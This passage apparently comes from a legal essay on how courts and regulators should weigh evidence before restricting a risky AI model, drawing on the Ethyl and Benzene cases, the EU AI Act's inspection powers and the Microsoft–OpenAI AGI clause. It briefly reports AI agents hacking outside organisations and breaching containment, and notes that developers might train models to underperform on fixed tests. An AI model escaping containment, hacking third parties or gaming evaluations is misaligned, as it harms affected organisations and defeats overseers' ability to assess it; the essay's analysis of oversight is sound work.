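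Johnson changed two of the inputs to figures he considered equally reasonable, and the same accelerator then showed a net benefit of $1.1 billion. About three quarters of the difference comes from the value of the research, which Posner had admitted to plucking "out of the air". The rest comes from lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. When Johnson instead used economists' usual figure of $5 million per life, the loss from extinction rose to $30 quadrillion. At Posner's odds, that is an expected loss of $30 billion, far more than the research could be worth. If the loss from extinction is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero.

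A judge could avoid this by applying the formula only when the probability rests on specific evidence, such as a test result or a known mechanism. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance by intuition, so multiplying either by an enormous harm produces a meaningless number. Both sides can also speculate, since a developer could reply that withdrawing its model might delay the cure for the next pandemic.

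At least one American court has come close to setting the threshold at zero. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that supported a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing, which was unlikely. The appeals court reversed him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would forbid any activity that carries some risk of death, including running the railway. The result itself is easier to defend, because the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip.

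Judges can't check the physics themselves, so Johnson suggests they estimate how likely the scientists are to be wrong by asking how new the theory is, how easily errors could have entered the work, and whether groupthink or self-interest affected it. He points out that physicists changed their safety argument twice in a decade. In 1999 they said accelerators were too weak to make black holes. When new theories suggested otherwise, they argued that any black holes would evaporate, and by 2008 they were relying on observations of dense stars.

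This approach can be useful even though it says nothing directly about black holes. Suppose a developer's safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If about one such analysis in 50 contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster is 5% when it does, the overall chance is

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.1%.

The judge should then treat the risk as about one in 1,000, however careful the developer's arithmetic was. Every large developer has a financial interest in its own models, so evidence of self-interest won't help the judge distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. A scientist who abandons a bad argument in public may also deserve more trust than one who never revises anything.

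Johnson observes that the plaintiffs' theory in the black hole case could be confirmed only by destroying the planet. A dispute about an AI model's hacking ability is easier in this respect, because testers can let the model attack a practice network and count its successes. These tests have weaknesses, but they give the judge evidence beyond the culture of the laboratory.

### Lead, benzene and nuclear waste

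Government agencies often act before harm has occurred, and American courts have spent fifty years working out how much evidence agencies need to do so. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed this if emissions from an additive "will endanger the public health or welfare". People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, so it was hard to prove how much harm came from petrol.

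In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a panel of the D.C. Circuit first ruled against the agency. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the panel required factual proof that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court vacated that decision and upheld the regulations in 1976, by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could assess the risk and, if it was significant, act to prevent the harm. Judge Skelly Wright described regulators as "unequipped with crystal balls" and explained that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one, which is roughly what the threshold formula implies.

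The EPA didn't have to prove harm, but it did need evidence of the risk, and the judges examined its studies at length. A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter describes the majority as allowing action "without factual proof", which is accurate only for proof of harm. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the lead in petrol declined. This supported the agency's decision, though one successful precaution doesn't show that precautions are usually worthwhile.

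The court had also given "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". A 2024 Supreme Court ruling requires federal judges to interpret statutes themselves, so an agency that wanted the same freedom over AI would need Congress to grant it clearly. Congress did that for air pollution in 1977 by changing the test to whether emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

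The Supreme Court was stricter in the *Benzene* case of 1980, when it struck down the federal workplace safety agency's new limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia. The agency had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said the agency had to show that the old level more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour significant.

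His opinion distinguishes the probability that the agency's finding is correct from the probability of harm. The agency has to be more than 50% sure of its finding, but it can find that a risk of 0.1% exists. A court could therefore keep the ordinary civil standard and still restrict a model that will probably never hurt anyone, as long as the law it applies allows restrictions based on risk. This is consistent with Lord Hoffmann's rule that a disputed fact either happened or did not, because the fact in dispute is whether the risk exists.

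For benzene, a risk of one in 1,000 means about one death among 1,000 exposed workers. For a single AI model, the judge would have to calculate the risk from quantities she can investigate. Suppose criminals would use the model in 20 serious attempts to attack hospitals each year, 1% of the attempts would succeed, and 5% of the successes would kill someone. The chance of a fatal attack would then be about 1% a year. To find the risk the model adds, she should subtract the chance that the same criminals would carry out a fatal attack with other tools.

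*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) is the main precedent for deference on such predictions. The nuclear regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This deference protected an agency that had treated a risk as negligible, so critics of an AI model would face the same obstacle if a future regulator declared the model safe. The nuclear regulator had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained its assumption, unlike the Department of War in its memorandum on Anthropic.

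### Four rules for the same dispute

A legislature could choose among several standards for the hospital lawsuit. The percentages in the table are examples.

| Rule | Result when the judge is 30% sure | Who benefits if nobody tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | The model stays on sale | The developer |
| 10% for a temporary order, 50% for a lasting one | The judge suspends the model while experts test it | The state at first, then the developer |
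| The developer must justify safety | The model comes off sale until the developer has better evidence | The state |
| A trigger fixed in advance by named tests | The test score decides | The developer, unless testing is compulsory |

The formula doesn't justify requiring less proof for a temporary order than for a lasting one on the ground of duration alone, though many people would accept a lower standard. A 60-day suspension does much less damage than a permanent ban if the model is harmless, but it also prevents only 60 days of danger. If the damage from a mistaken order and the harm prevented by a correct one shrink in the same proportion, *M*/*R* and the threshold stay the same.

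The better reason is that the judge can learn more about the model during the 60 days. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the model has the ability, and the experts' tests would detect it 90% of the time if the model had it. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to about 1%, and she can lift the order. If they find the ability, the order will have protected the hospitals in the meantime. This works only if somebody runs the tests. It also assumes that the developer can recover, which may be wrong if its customers have signed long contracts with a rival by the time the order ends.

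American judges have limited room to apply such a rule. Johnson describes a sliding scale on which a plaintiff needed to raise only "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardship tipped sharply in its favour. But since *Winter*, the plaintiff has also had to show that irreparable harm is likely, and a harm with a 10% chance of occurring is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word. A legislature would probably have to set the lower threshold.

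*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a general-purpose model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" that the provider has broken the AI Act. "Prima facie" means that the evidence supports the finding at first sight. This standard applies to the breach, so the Commission could not impose an interim ban on even a very dangerous model if its provider appeared to have followed the rules.

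For other measures, the Act describes levels of suspicion in words. Its scientific panel can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk (Article 90). The Commission can request mitigation when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (Article 93). But the same article sets no level of concern for withdrawing a model altogether and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from requesting withdrawal on a hunch, but a developer can't tell from the text how much evidence would be enough.

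The developer of a new medicine normally has to show that it is safe. Courts have sometimes moved in this direction for other products. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* describes a 1975 ruling on vinyl chloride, a chemical that had caused cancer in factory workers. Once the government had proved the danger, the industry in effect had to prove that it couldn't meet the new limit. This rule is milder than the one for medicines because the government still had to prove the danger first.

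A developer can't prove that its model will never break into a hospital's network, so the law would have to set an achievable standard. For example, it could require evidence that the model, with skilled prompting and tools, succeeds less than 1% of the time on named practice networks. About 300 independent attempts would be enough if all of them failed. Under a vaguer duty to show safety, Anthropic might have lost even though METR's reviewers agreed with its conclusion.

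If the legislature fixes a trigger in advance, the court does not have to weigh the competing harms itself, and the developer knows the trigger before it spends money on a release. But the error rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Suppose the law wants to catch models that succeed in 20% of break-in attempts and spare those that succeed in 5%, and sets the trigger at 3 successes in 20 attempts. It would miss about 21% of the first kind of model and wrongly catch about 8% of the second. With a trigger of 12 successes in 100 attempts, both error rates would be about 1% or less.

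A fixed test also goes out of date. Developers may train their models to do badly on it, and attackers may find methods that it doesn't cover. An agency could update the test every few months, as long as it published each version before applying it.

For the hospital dispute, a combination of these rules seems best. The legislature would name the tests and the score that leads to a temporary suspension, and the developer would have to let independent experts run the tests. To get a lasting ban, the state would have to prove a significant risk on the balance of probabilities. The developer would then be responsible for providing the access that only it can give, and the state would have a reason to finish its investigation.

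### Who should decide what the model can do?

A judge who hears one expert from each side benefits from cross-examination, but her evidence is only as good as the tests the parties could afford. She could appoint her own experts. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of American lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused disease of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show a link. Many courts could use the panel's careful review instead of holding hundreds of separate contests between hired experts. But the review took two years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

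The European Commission has much stronger powers than most judges. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or use independent experts if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the July 2026 regulation, access may include the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine for refusal at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

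The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This is sensible, because a provider that saw the prompts could train the model to refuse them. But the logs might be the only way to check whether the testers made a mistake, so the Commission should keep its own record and let the provider's outside experts examine it afterwards.

When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban could exclude many of the people with the most experience of these tests, because they have worked with developers. The Commission's other weakness is that it investigates, brings and decides the case. A provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.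 The regulation doesn't let the provider cross-examine the experts, although the provider can challenge the final decision in the EU courts.

These powers are new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. This matters because a power to keep a model off the market would do little about damage the model causes before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

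The scientific panel helped write the questions for the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had since made. Asking for every case helps avoid a selective account, but the companies still identify the cases themselves. The Commission has not published a finding against either company.

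Private companies can also agree on a fact-finder by contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make this definition more precise. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits would be fairly easy to measure, but a company can make large profits from a modest product or lose money on a very capable system.

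In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to want an early declaration and Microsoft a reason to want a late one, so a neutral panel made sense. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who would sit on the panel, what tests it would use or what standard of proof it would apply. The panel also couldn't start an inquiry itself, whereas the EU's scientific panel can issue an alert whether or not a developer wants one.

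Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed the arrangement in February 2026 and replaced it two months later. Under the 27 April terms, Microsoft has a licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies settled on dates and a cap on payments, which are much easier to verify than AGI. A court deciding whether a model endangers hospitals can't replace that question with one that is easier to verify.

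### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

The best proof that a model can break into a hospital's network may be a complete record of it doing so, but that record would also show others how to repeat the attack. Courts normally publish their reasons and let each side see the other's evidence, but publishing this evidence could cause the harm the state is trying to prevent.

The July regulation offers one model for handling such evidence. The provider receives a redacted version of the documents the Commission relies on. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the whole file, if necessary only at the Commission's premises, but they may not share it with the provider. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, after weighing the right to be heard against the harm disclosure would do to whoever submitted it. These rules seem designed mainly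 for business secrets. The balancing test doesn't mention harm to the public, which would be the main concern with instructions for attacking a hospital.

Keeping evidence from a party makes it harder to expose mistakes. In national security cases, British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party but generally can't discuss the evidence with that party. An advocate who couldn't ask an AI developer's engineers about a suspicious log entry might miss an innocent explanation that would be obvious to them.

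A court can often let the developer see the sealed record of an attack, because a developer whose own model produced the attack can probably reproduce the method. The court mainly needs to keep the record from the public and rival companies. Experts from both sides could repeat the attack on an isolated network to confirm the result. The published judgment could then state the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate without describing the method. The court could also publish a hash of the sealed record to expose any later tampering.

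The case is harder if the state's expert discovered the weakness with a different tool and the developer doesn't know about the weakness. A neutral expert could then examine the method and tell the judge whether the developer's model had found the weakness without help. Whichever procedure the court uses, it should set a date to reconsider the secrecy. Once the hospitals have repaired the weakness, other researchers should be able to look for errors in the evidence.

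### When the model changes

A finding that a model can do something remains true as long as the developer does not change the weights or tools. A finding that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous is less durable, because a better prompt could later reveal an ability the model already had. A proven ability can also become less dangerous, for example when hospitals improve their defences. A court should therefore record exactly which version and conditions its finding covers, and keep any restriction open to review.

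Under the July regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if there is a "significant change to the systemic risks" from the model, if the provider supplied misleading information, or if agreed safeguards didn't work. Rule 60 gives American courts a similar power over orders about future conduct. Neither system sets a routine expiry date for findings about AI models.

A restriction could be set to lapse after a year unless the state showed that the risk remained. The developer could ask for an earlier review by presenting a new version and test results from experts who had the same access as before. A model with a new name but nearly the same weights should stay under the restriction until then, or the developer could escape any order with a trivial update.

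If the state loses the first case, it should be able to reopen it with a new result, but not too easily. Suppose it repeats a test every month, and the test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The court could require a second team to reproduce the result before it reopens the case. If both teams' tests had that error rate and independent errors, the chance of a false alarm in a year would fall to about 3%.
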